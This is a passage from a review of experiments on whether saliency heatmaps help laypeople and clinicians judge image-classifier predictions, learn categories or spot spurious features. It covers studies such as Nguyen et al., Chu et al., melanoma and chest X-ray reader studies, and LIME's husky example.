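Recent studies have mostly not tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's output. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested six vision transformers, including CLIP, with 377 participants. People predicted where in a new image one of the model's internal features would respond, but there was no comparison group without explanations. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of a painting that they considered relevant to a phrase such as "Virgin Mary" and then ranked seven heatmaps.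 The ranking measures agreement with the viewer's own idea of what matters, so a sensible-looking heatmap would rank well even if the model relied on the picture frame. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, using automatic scores and no participants.

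Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with vision transformers or multimodal models, testing how well people predict a model's labels after training with or without heatmaps. The husky result is perhaps the most likely to hold for newer models, because the rule "check for snow" is just as easy to learn whichever type of network uses it. But the heatmaps must mark the snow, and Bilgiç and colleagues' work gives some reason to doubt that attribution methods carried over from older networks will do so reliably.

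## Do heatmaps help people judge whether a prediction is right?

People who use a classifier usually see its label and have to decide whether to believe it. A heatmap could help if it looked different for right and wrong labels, for instance by marking the bird when the predicted species is right and a branch when it is wrong.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 laypeople and 11 machine learning researchers. Participants saw a photograph with the ResNet-34 network's top label and confidence score, then said whether the label was right. About half the laypeople judged photographs from ImageNet, which includes many everyday objects, and the rest judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds.

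In each half, five groups of 30 to 35 people received different help. The baseline group had only the confidence score. Two groups also had a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, the perturbation method Shen and Huang used. A fourth group had a control heatmap from a separate network that marks the most conspicuous object. The fifth group saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours among the training images of the predicted class. Before every question, all the groups read a short definition of the label and saw three random training images of the class, so even the baseline group had some idea what a lorikeet or a Gordon setter looks like.

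The researchers chose 450 photographs for each half. The label was right for 150 and wrong for another 150. The remaining 150 were adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes computed to make the classifier err. Participants did not know that some images were adversarial.

| Help in addition to the label | ImageNet (% correct) | Dog breeds (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
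| Confidence score and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence score and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence score and control heatmap | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence score and three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made practically no difference, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, even though one of them, the control, contained no information about the classifier. The nearest neighbours did better, and their lead over Grad-CAM and the control heatmap was statistically significant. On images of dogs, no explanation helped, and people shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or nearest neighbours did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score.

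Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent. All the ImageNet groups beat that figure. The dog groups accepted far too many labels, and none of them beat it.

Nguyen and colleagues looked at individual photographs to find out why the neighbours helped on ImageNet. In one case, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The three lorikeets shown as neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so participants could see the mistake. Grad-CAM tended to mark the main object whether the label was right or wrong. The neighbours could also confirm a right label. For example, close-up pictures of African hunting dogs helped people recognise one that was partly hidden.

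The 11 researchers, all doctoral students or postdocs, worked only on ImageNet. The six shown nearest neighbours got 76.67 per cent right, and the five shown Grad-CAM got 68.00 per cent. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, and no expert group worked without an explanation. Still, there is no sign that people who know how Grad-CAM works benefit more from it on this task.

### Over-reliance

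An explanation can change many of people's answers without changing how many they get right. Suppose a classifier labels 100 bird photographs, 50 correctly and 50 wrongly, and a participant judges whether each label is right. Without a heatmap, she accepts 38 of the correct labels and 30 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other 20 wrong labels, so her score is 58 out of 100.

Now she sees a heatmap with every label. It nearly always marks the bird's head, which looks sensible, so she agrees more readily. She accepts 43 of the right labels and 35 of the wrong ones, five more of each than before. Her score is still 58, the 43 right labels she accepted plus the 15 wrong ones she rejected.

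In general, let $p$ be the share of labels that are right, and let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_W$ be the changes in how often she accepts right and wrong labels. Her accuracy changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = p\,\Delta_R - (1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

In the example, the heatmap raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points. If half the labels are right, the two terms cancel and her accuracy stays the same. If 80 per cent are right, her accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points. If only a third are right, as in the full set of photographs that Nguyen and colleagues used, it falls by about three points. In all three cases, the heatmap doesn't change her ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, because the gap between her two acceptance rates is 16 points with or without it.

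The same gap can be worked out for the dog experiment. These figures leave out the adversarial images, so half the labels are right.

| Help in addition to the label | Accepted right labels (%) | Accepted wrong labels (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 75.1 | 58.3 | 16.8 |
| Confidence score and Grad-CAM | 77.9 | 60.5 | 17.4 |
| Confidence score and Extremal Perturbation | 79.0 | 67.5 | 11.5 |
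| Confidence score and control heatmap | 71.2 | 53.8 | 17.4 |
| Confidence score and three nearest neighbours | 79.6 | 67.0 | 12.6 |

Grad-CAM had a similar effect to the one in the invented example, but smaller. It raised acceptance of right and wrong labels by two or three points each. Extremal Perturbation and the nearest neighbours hurt people's judgement, because they raised acceptance of wrong labels by about nine points and of right labels by only about four. The control heatmap lowered both rates. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people rejected more labels because these heatmaps looked poor.

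The neighbours probably misled people on dogs because the classifier confused similar breeds. When it did, the three nearest images of the wrong breed looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph, so a layperson had no reason to reject the label. Heatmaps marked a broad region of the dog's body without singling out the feature that distinguishes one breed from another. On ImageNet, where people know the categories, the neighbours helped people judge both right and wrong labels, raising acceptance of right ones from 85.6 to 89.3 per cent and lowering acceptance of wrong ones from 39.2 to 36.7 per cent. Grad-CAM again raised both rates, to 89.1 and 40.6 per cent.

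Müller lists five other experiments that found over-reliance, in which heatmaps made people agree with the model more often without making them more accurate. In one of these, Cau and colleagues (2023) asked people to classify handwritten digits. Heatmaps led them to agree more with the model's low-confidence outputs and less with its high-confidence ones. Müller also describes a study in which heatmaps that marked sensible regions were a disadvantage, because they led people to agree with the model whether or not it was right.

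### Ordinary photographs

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose an unusual set of 450 photographs. They sorted the 300 natural ones by the classifier's confidence to find out how people cope with different kinds of error. Easy photographs had a right label with confidence of at least 0.8, or a wrong label with confidence below 0.3. Hard photographs had a right label with confidence below 0.3, or a wrong label with confidence of at least 0.8. Medium ones had confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. Each of the six combinations of difficulty and correctness contained 50 photographs.

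With this mix, a high confidence score was as likely to accompany a wrong label as a right one. In ordinary use, confident errors are much rarer. Easy photographs make up about 75 per cent of the ImageNet images in the three difficulty levels, and hard ones less than 8 per cent. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis, in which they left out the adversarial images and weighted each of the six bins by how common it is in the original collection:

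$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \sum_{b} R_b \times \text{Acc}_b$$

Here $R_b$ is the share of natural photographs that fall into bin $b$, and $\text{Acc}_b$ is the accuracy of participants on that bin.

On ImageNet, the weighted accuracy was 84.79 per cent for people with only the confidence score and 88.77 per cent for people with Grad-CAM, the best of the heatmaps. This gain of about four points did not appear in the first analysis. Most of it comes from easy photographs with correct labels, of which the baseline group accepted 92.2 per cent and the Grad-CAM group accepted 98.0 per cent. These made up one ninth of the photographs in the first analysis but are by far the most common kind in the second.

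There are two reasons not to read this as evidence that Grad-CAM helps people understand the classifier. First, people with the control heatmap accepted 95.7 per cent of the easy correct labels, a gain more than half as large as Grad-CAM's, and their weighted accuracy was also higher than the baseline group's. An overlay that marks the main object may simply reassure people who would otherwise have rejected a correct label. Second, each group made only about 100 judgements in this bin, so the difference between 92 and 98 per cent is about six answers.

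For dogs, the weighting turns the ranking around. The nearest-neighbour group, which had been among the worst, became the best, with 82.88 per cent. Easy photographs with right labels make up 70.9 per cent of the dog images in this estimate, and the neighbours raised acceptance of those from 86.7 to 97.5 per cent. That alone adds

$$0.709 \times (97.5 - 86.7) \approx 7.7$$

percentage points. People with neighbours still accepted more wrong labels, but wrong labels are now so rare that this barely affects the average.

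Nguyen and colleagues also compared these groups with an automatic rule that accepts a label if the confidence score is at least 0.55 (0.50 for dogs) and rejects it otherwise. The rule was right for 80.79 per cent of ImageNet photographs and 81.14 per cent of dogs. On these figures, all the ImageNet groups beat the rule, but the only dog group that did was the one shown neighbours.

This comparison is less reliable than the one between groups. The rule's accuracy covers the whole collection, but the weighted estimates leave out photographs with confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. Among the remaining photographs, the rule is right about every easy one and wrong about every hard one. If it is right about half of the medium ones, it scores about 84 per cent on both collections. The ImageNet baseline group would then do about as well as the rule, and the dog group with neighbours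 would do slightly worse.

Heatmaps may help a little with average accuracy on ordinary images, which is what matters to someone sorting holiday photographs. But when mistakes have serious consequences, the person checking labels cares mostly about the wrong ones. On wrong labels for natural ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM users were right 59.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.8 per cent for the baseline group. Automatic heatmap scores hardly correlated with how well the same participants did, so there is little support here for using those scores to choose a heatmap.

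### Guessing a person's age

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested decision support more directly. It asked 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk to guess the age of a person in a photograph. In most conditions, they could also see a neural network's guess. The network predicts a number, so it is not strictly a classifier, but the heatmaps work the same way. Age suits this kind of experiment because people and networks are both fairly good at guessing it and often disagree. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network had been more accurate than earlier human guesses on half of them and less accurate on the other half.

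The main question was whether a bad heatmap would make people trust the guesses less. All the participants who saw a guess got it from the same good network, but the heatmaps came from three sources. The first set came from applying Integrated Gradients to that network, and mostly marked the areas around the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose. The second set came from a different network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These heatmaps often marked the background as well as the face. The third set was random blobs near the edge of the picture, unrelated to any network.

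| What participants saw besides the photograph | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| The network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and its real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Guess and heatmap from the network that used the background | 8.5 |
| Guess and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Guess from a fallible "teammate" called Pat | 8.0 |
| Guess as a range of ages | 8.0 |

The network's guess clearly helped, but adding a heatmap did not change people's accuracy significantly. Of the three heatmaps, the real one gave the best accuracy and the random one the worst, as one would expect if quality mattered a little. Chu and colleagues had enough participants to detect a difference of one year with 93 per cent probability, so they can rule out a large effect with some confidence, but not one of a few months. Two easy additions did as much for accuracy as a real heatmap: giving the network a name and a cartoon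 robot's face, and showing a range such as 27–35 instead of a single number.

The researchers measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the network's. None of the heatmaps significantly changed this distance, even for photographs where the network was far off. People seem to have judged the network by whether its age guesses were plausible, although a heatmap highlighting a random patch of wall should have been a warning. One participant wrote that it "did a poor job recognizing face or features but the ages sound mostly correct". When asked how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, people gave the real heatmaps an average of 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71.

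Ignoring the random heatmaps did not mislead participants, because the guesses came from a good network. But they could not have known that the network was good. If the heatmap had accurately shown that a network relied on the wall, the same people would probably have trusted that network too.

Even a perfect heatmap might not have improved the guesses. Participants said they looked at the marked areas and considered the wrinkles there. Müller suggests that they already knew where to look but had trouble turning a wrinkle into a number of years. In another condition, Chu and colleagues hid the network's guesses and told people in words which regions of the face matter most, based on a count of 200 heatmaps. This reduced the average error by 1.2 years, while showing the guess reduced it by 1.8 years. Individual heatmaps without the guess had little effect. General advice about where to look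 may therefore be more useful than a separate heatmap for each face.

### Teaching people to tell categories apart

Heatmaps have a better record as teaching material. The learner sees labelled examples with heatmaps, then classifies new images on her own. She sees no model output during the test, so over-reliance cannot affect her score. The teacher also computes each heatmap for the true label, so the learner never sees a persuasive explanation of a mistake.

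Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, taught Mechanical Turk workers to recognise either five butterfly species, three kinds of retinal scan (normal or with one of two diseases), or three handwritten Chinese characters. Each worker classified 20 teaching images, with feedback after each one. Some saw only the correct label, while others also saw a heatmap from Class Activation Mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, which alternated with the image every half second. All of them then classified 20 new images without feedback. Each combination of image set and teaching method had about 40 workers.

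| Teaching method | Butterflies (% correct) | Retinal scans (% correct) | Chinese characters (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, label only | 65.20 | 51.05 | 47.05 |
| Random images, label and heatmap | 67.31 | 62.58 | 58.90 |
| Images chosen by STRICT, label only | 65.00 | 64.63 | 51.91 |
| Images chosen by EXPLAIN, label and heatmap | 68.33 | 72.38 | 46.35 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in the heatmaps. The heatmaps added about 12 points for retinal scans and for Chinese characters, but only two for butterflies, a difference that could easily be chance. Many learners still confused three very similar butterfly species at the end. Mac Aodha and colleagues point out that the retinal scans were well aligned and had no distracting background, so the heatmaps could mark the signs of disease precisely. The learners had probably never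 seen such a scan before, so they had the most to gain from being shown where to look.

The other two rows involve algorithms that choose which images to teach. STRICT, an older method, models the learner as someone who holds a rule for sorting images and switches to another when the rule fails. It picks the images that should eliminate the most bad rules. EXPLAIN, which Mac Aodha and colleagues designed, also prefers typical images and heatmaps that are easy to read. It estimates how hard a heatmap is to read from its entropy:

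$$\text{diff}(e) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} e(j)\,\log e(j)$$

$J$ is the number of pixels, and $e(j)$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $j$, between 0 and 1. A pixel with a value of 0 or 1 adds nothing to the score, so a heatmap with a patch of 1s on a background of 0s scores 0. A heatmap with a value of 0.4 everywhere scores about 0.37, close to the maximum. EXPLAIN would therefore select a butterfly image whose heatmap has one bright patch on the wing over one whose heatmap is faint all over.

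EXPLAIN worked best for retinal scans and failed for Chinese characters, where learners did slightly worse than with random images and no heatmaps. It picked a very atypical character as the fourth example, and most learners got it wrong. The researchers suspected that the network's measure of which characters look alike did not match people's. They built a new measure from how workers grouped the characters by appearance, and rated the heatmaps by hand. Accuracy with EXPLAIN then rose to 65.44 per cent, compared with 53.06 per cent for STRICT with the new measure. A poor choice of examples can evidently cancel out the benefit of a heatmap.

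An ordinary heatmap shows what counts towards one class, but a learner who confuses two sparrow species needs to know what separates them. *SCOUT* (2020) proposed heatmaps that mark the regions favouring the classifier's label over a second class the user names. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, combine such "why not" explanations with ordinary heatmaps, which they consider of limited use when classes differ only in subtle details. According to Müller, their learners classified new images more accurately after training with heatmaps, and did better than learners who had seen randomly chosen regions. Müller, whose literature search ended in February 2024, found that learning categories was the only task about the image itself in which heatmaps consistently helped.

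*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) tested explanations that pair a region of one bird photograph with a region of another that, if swapped in, would change the classifier's output. Graduate students in machine learning studied nine examples of two species from the CUB dataset and then classified five new photographs. They got 71.09 per cent right after training without explanations, 74.29 per cent with Grad-CAM and 78.77 per cent with the paired regions. This ranking is plausible but weakly supported. The difference between paired regions and no explanations reached only 87 per cent confidence, short of the usual 95, and the difference between paired regions and Grad-CAM reached 51 per cent.

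The pairs are also of little use if they match different parts of the birds, such as a head with a wing. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) describes a method that favours pairs showing the same part of both birds. Crowd workers studied ten pairs of training images in a set-up that made them rely only on the regions in the explanation. They learned to tell the species apart better when the regions showed the same part. This makes sense, since two beaks side by side show the learner what to compare.

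## Do explanations help doctors who read medical images?

Doctors know the conditions they diagnose far better than the laypeople who judged dog breeds knew those breeds, so they might get more out of an explanation. A dermatologist can check whether the region marked on a mole contains a sign of cancer. But she may already know where to look, in which case the explanation adds little.

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images under different conditions. In the studies that isolate the effect of explanations, clinicians were about one to five percentage points more accurate with the model's output and an explanation than with the output alone. Explanations did little to protect clinicians when the model was wrong.

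### Melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles) in magnified photographs. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas. In the first phase, they saw the classifier's diagnosis. In the second, they saw the same photographs and diagnoses with an explanation added. The explanation named a feature that dermatologists look for and outlined where it was. The classifier had learned these features from photographs that dermatologists had annotated, much as a concept bottleneck model does.

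The dermatologists' accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the diagnosis alone and 82.7 per cent with the explanation (p = 0.013). Over 16 photographs, the gain was about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but the studies they cite come from radiology. Practice could also have made the dermatologists better at the task even if they remembered none of the lesions.

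The dermatologists may also have deferred to the classifier more often in the second phase. In the 753 readings that the researchers analysed for eye movements, the dermatologists disagreed with it 109 times in the first phase and 95 times in the second. Since the classifier scored 86.5 per cent on its test images, deferring more could by itself have raised their accuracy.

An earlier study from the same group found a smaller effect. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested 116 clinicians in three phases. Their average accuracy was 66.2 per cent without any help, 72.3 per cent with the classifier's diagnosis and 73.2 per cent with the diagnosis and an explanation. The diagnosis clearly improved accuracy, but adding the explanation brought no statistically significant further improvement (p = 0.34).

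In the 2024 study, clinicians agreed with 63 per cent of the classifier's wrong diagnoses when they saw no explanation and 67.9 per cent when they saw one. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, their accuracy on these lesions fell from 37 to about 32 per cent. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.126), but it gives no sign that the explanations helped clinicians catch errors.

The researchers suggest several reasons why the later study found a larger benefit. Its classifier was more accurate, and its explanations showed only the feature the classifier was most confident about, whereas the earlier study's explanations listed every feature its classifier had detected. The earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust for every lesion, which may have distracted them.

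These explanations for the difference between the two studies' results are plausible, but the true difference may be small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the gain, estimated from the published p-values, are roughly 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points in the 2025 study and −1.0 to 2.8 in the 2024 study. A true gain of one or two points would fit both.

The studies also differ on whether more experienced clinicians benefit more, but they measured experience differently. In the 2024 study, clinicians gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2) if they more regularly used dermoscopy, the technique used to take these photographs. In the 2025 study, there was no relationship between clinicians' gains and their years as a dermatologist.

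### Separating the heatmap from the prediction

In the 2024 study, accuracy rose by seven points between the first phase and the third, but the classifier's diagnosis alone accounted for six of them. Without the middle phase, in which doctors saw the diagnosis but no explanation, the explanations would have looked much more helpful.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent alone to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, a statistically significant gain. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant.

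The best result for heatmaps comes from chest X-rays. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 images. One group saw only the model's prediction, and another also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on images with and without lesions, was 79.1 per cent for the first group and 83.8 per cent for the second (p = 0.010). Each group had different radiologists, so practice cannot explain the gain. However, the confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

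Some of the most impressive results come from studies that cannot isolate the heatmap's effect. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) compared how accurately pathologists read tissue slides with and without a model called BRAVE. It randomized the order and left four weeks between the two readings, which makes it one of the more careful designs. Across 3,824 readings, average balanced accuracy rose from 88.5 to 95.1 per cent with BRAVE. But BRAVE supplied a probability score and a heatmap together, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the heatmap. The results from neurosurgeons and dermatologists suggest that most of it came from the score.

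*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an even higher final accuracy, but its evidence is weaker. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and reading time fell by about a quarter. Practice could again explain much of the improvement, and with three readers, the result also depends heavily on which radiologists took part.

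### Healthy patients

An average can also hide different effects on healthy and sick patients. Rory Sayres and colleagues at Google studied this in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (2019). Ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the eye's blood vessels. They graded without assistance, with a model's grades, or with those grades and a heatmap from Integrated Gradients. Nale (2018) reported on a conference version of the study, in which nine ophthalmologists read more than 1,800 images.

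Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* reports that general ophthalmologists matched the reference grade 46.3 per cent of the time without help, while the model matched it 57.9 per cent of the time. Retina specialists scored 62.3 per cent, which was not significantly better than the model. With assistance, the general ophthalmologists became as accurate as the model but no more so, while the specialists became more accurate than the model.

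Heatmaps improved the doctors' grading of diseased eyes. But they made the doctors less accurate on healthy eyes, as the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* also notes. This drop was entirely due to over-diagnosis, since the only possible mistake on a healthy eye is to diagnose disease that isn't there. Heatmaps may encourage this mistake because they always highlight something, even on a healthy retina, and a doctor who studies the highlighted spot may mistake a harmless irregularity for a small haemorrhage.

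How much the lower accuracy on healthy eyes matters depends on who is being screened. If nine out of ten eyes are healthy, losing one percentage point on healthy eyes cancels out a nine-point gain on diseased ones in the overall accuracy. Missing retinopathy is the more serious mistake, though, because it can lead to blindness, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presented the work as a way to increase doctors' accuracy and confidence, which leaves out this trade-off.

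The chest X-ray experiment points in the opposite direction. Both groups of radiologists had the same disease detection rate, 90.4 per cent. If that is the share of X-rays with lesions that they caught, the whole gain in balanced accuracy must come from images without lesions. The radiologists with heatmaps would have cleared about 77 per cent of those correctly, compared with about 68 per cent for the other group:

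$$2 \times 83.8 - 90.4 = 77.2 \qquad 2 \times 79.1 - 90.4 = 67.8$$

Here the heatmaps seem to have prevented false alarms, possibly because a lung lesion is fairly distinct. A radiologist who finds nothing at the marked spot can dismiss the alarm, whereas the earliest signs of retinopathy are tiny and easy to imagine when they aren't there. The two studies differ in too many other ways to test this idea.

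### When the model is wrong

Regulators and researchers have hoped that explanations would help doctors notice when a model relies on the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The descriptions included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

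Each participant assessed two patients without a model, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one (Miliard, *JAMA research*). Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps on the X-rays. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

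Without a model, participants got 73 per cent of the diagnoses right. The figures below are that baseline plus the changes reported by Malcom and Smith and by The Hospitalist.

| What participants saw | Standard model (% correct) | Biased model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75.9 | 61.7 |
| Prediction and heatmap | 77.4 | 63.9 |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of those points. The heatmaps made almost as much difference with the standard model, so participants do not seem to have used them to identify the bad predictions. Most of the lost accuracy came from participants diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

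This result is stronger evidence against heatmaps as a safeguard than most null results. The trial was large, and the researchers chose heatmaps they thought would be obviously wrong. Participants also had the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, which gave them good grounds to reject the model's output. But they were not radiologists, who might have noticed sooner that the marked regions were irrelevant. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians need to understand what an explanation means before they can use it.

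In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University tested two types of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses with 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest practiced internal or emergency medicine. A local explanation drew a box around the region that supported the diagnosis. A global explanation showed a typical X-ray of the diagnosed condition beside the patient's own and stated that the system had found them similar. Each physician saw one type of explanation and read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated system, which was right about six and wrong about two.

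| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right (%) | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong (%) | 23.6 | 26.1 |
| Time spent on right advice (seconds) | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Time spent on wrong advice (seconds) | 19.6 | 23.5 |

When the advice was right, the boxes helped significantly more than the other type of explanation. When it was wrong, neither type helped much, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Participants with boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. It helped in this experiment because three quarters of the advice was right.

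When the advice was right, boxes helped only the other physicians if the confidence score was high, and only the radiologists if it was low. This pattern is hard to explain, but the researchers suggest that high scores easily swayed non-specialists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of the comparison image when the score was low.

Three radiologists created both types of explanation by hand, so the boxes are probably more sensible than the heatmaps an attribution method would produce. Because every participant saw an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether either type is better than the advice alone.

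Doctors can also reject a correct prediction because the heatmap looks wrong, and a sensible-looking heatmap may not persuade them. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that all eight readers at first thought was benign. Two weeks later, they saw the model's correct diagnosis with its heatmap. Seven thought the heatmap marked the wrong region, and seven stuck to their wrong diagnosis. For a benign lesion, all eight thought the model had focused on a relevant region, yet five still wrongly called the lesion malignant. The researchers picked these cases because they were controversial, so we can't infer from them how often doctors reject correct predictions.

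### Confidence, trust and reading time

Explanations often affect doctors' confidence and trust more than their accuracy. In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the classifier by about 18 per cent, while accuracy hardly changed. Clinicians trusted the classifier about equally when its certainty was high (average rating 6.95) and when it was low (6.96), although the explanations showed them which it was. Higher confidence without higher accuracy could do harm if it made doctors less willing to ask for a second opinion.

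Other studies found no such boost. The Johns Hopkins team found that the type of explanation affected physicians' accuracy but made no significant difference to their confidence or to how useful they considered the advice. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed five heatmaps for a muscle disease. Most found them of limited diagnostic value, and some disagreed with the marked regions. Among seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, however, four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

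Lower trust can be a good result when a system's advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that also covers systems that do not use images, describes two studies in which explanations of wrong advice made clinicians trust the system less. Jabbour and colleagues had hoped their explanations would have the same effect.

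The evidence on reading time is just as mixed. In the version of Sayres's study that Nale reported, assistance added 10 to 30 seconds per retinal image, although grading became faster as the doctors gained experience with the system. When dermatologists in the 2025 melanoma study agreed with the classifier, they looked at an average of 16.7 points on the screen with explanations and 14.2 without. Pathologists using BRAVE took 133 seconds per case instead of 158. Tissue slides are large and slow to search, so pointing to a suspicious area may save more time there than on a small photograph of a mole.

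Doctors may prefer to consult a heatmap after forming their own opinion. *Co-Annotator* (2026) tested a system that marks signs of macular degeneration, an eye disease, on retinal images. Trainee ophthalmologists usually read the image first and then switched on the heatmap to check their impression. They asked for "2 or 3 main points of interest" instead of a map covering the whole image. The system saved them little time, but their accuracy did not drop.

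### From reader studies to the clinic

Disease is usually far more common in reader studies than in a clinic. Half the lesions in the 2025 melanoma study were melanomas, and every lesion had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy. Most moles a dermatologist sees are clearly benign. The participants also had no information about the patient, such as age or whether the mole had changed. A dermatologist with that information may have less use for an explanation.

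Viewing conditions in studies can also differ from normal practice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, and their accuracy was lower than the researchers had expected. Doctors struggling with a poor display might rely on a model more than they would at work.

Simulated advice lets researchers control how often the model is wrong, but the results can be hard to interpret if everyone gets wrong advice on the same images. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, the advice was right for 18 chest X-rays and wrong for the same six for every participant. If participants did worse on those six, the researchers could not tell whether the wrong advice had misled them or the X-rays were harder. The Johns Hopkins team avoided this problem by randomly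 assigning right and wrong advice to the X-rays for each participant.

The mixed results are typical of the wider literature. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of clinicians' performance. Five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. Counting studies this way gives a study with three readers the same weight as one with several hundred, and many of the studies are weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

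## Do heatmaps reveal when a classifier relies on the wrong features?

A developer looking for a spurious feature can study many of a classifier's outputs together and only has to notice the pattern once, whereas a doctor or birder using the classifier has to judge each output separately. Developers can rarely detect reliance on a spurious feature from test accuracy, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same feature.

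*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives an example with text. A classifier trained to separate online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity got 94.0 per cent of test posts from the same collection right. It got only 57.3 per cent of web pages about the two subjects right, because the posts contained giveaways, such as authors' names, that do not carry over to other texts. A version trained without many of these giveaways scored 88.6 per cent on posts and 69.0 per cent on web pages, so a developer who compared only the scores on posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on web pages.

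### Huskies on snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to test whether explanations can expose this kind of fault. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

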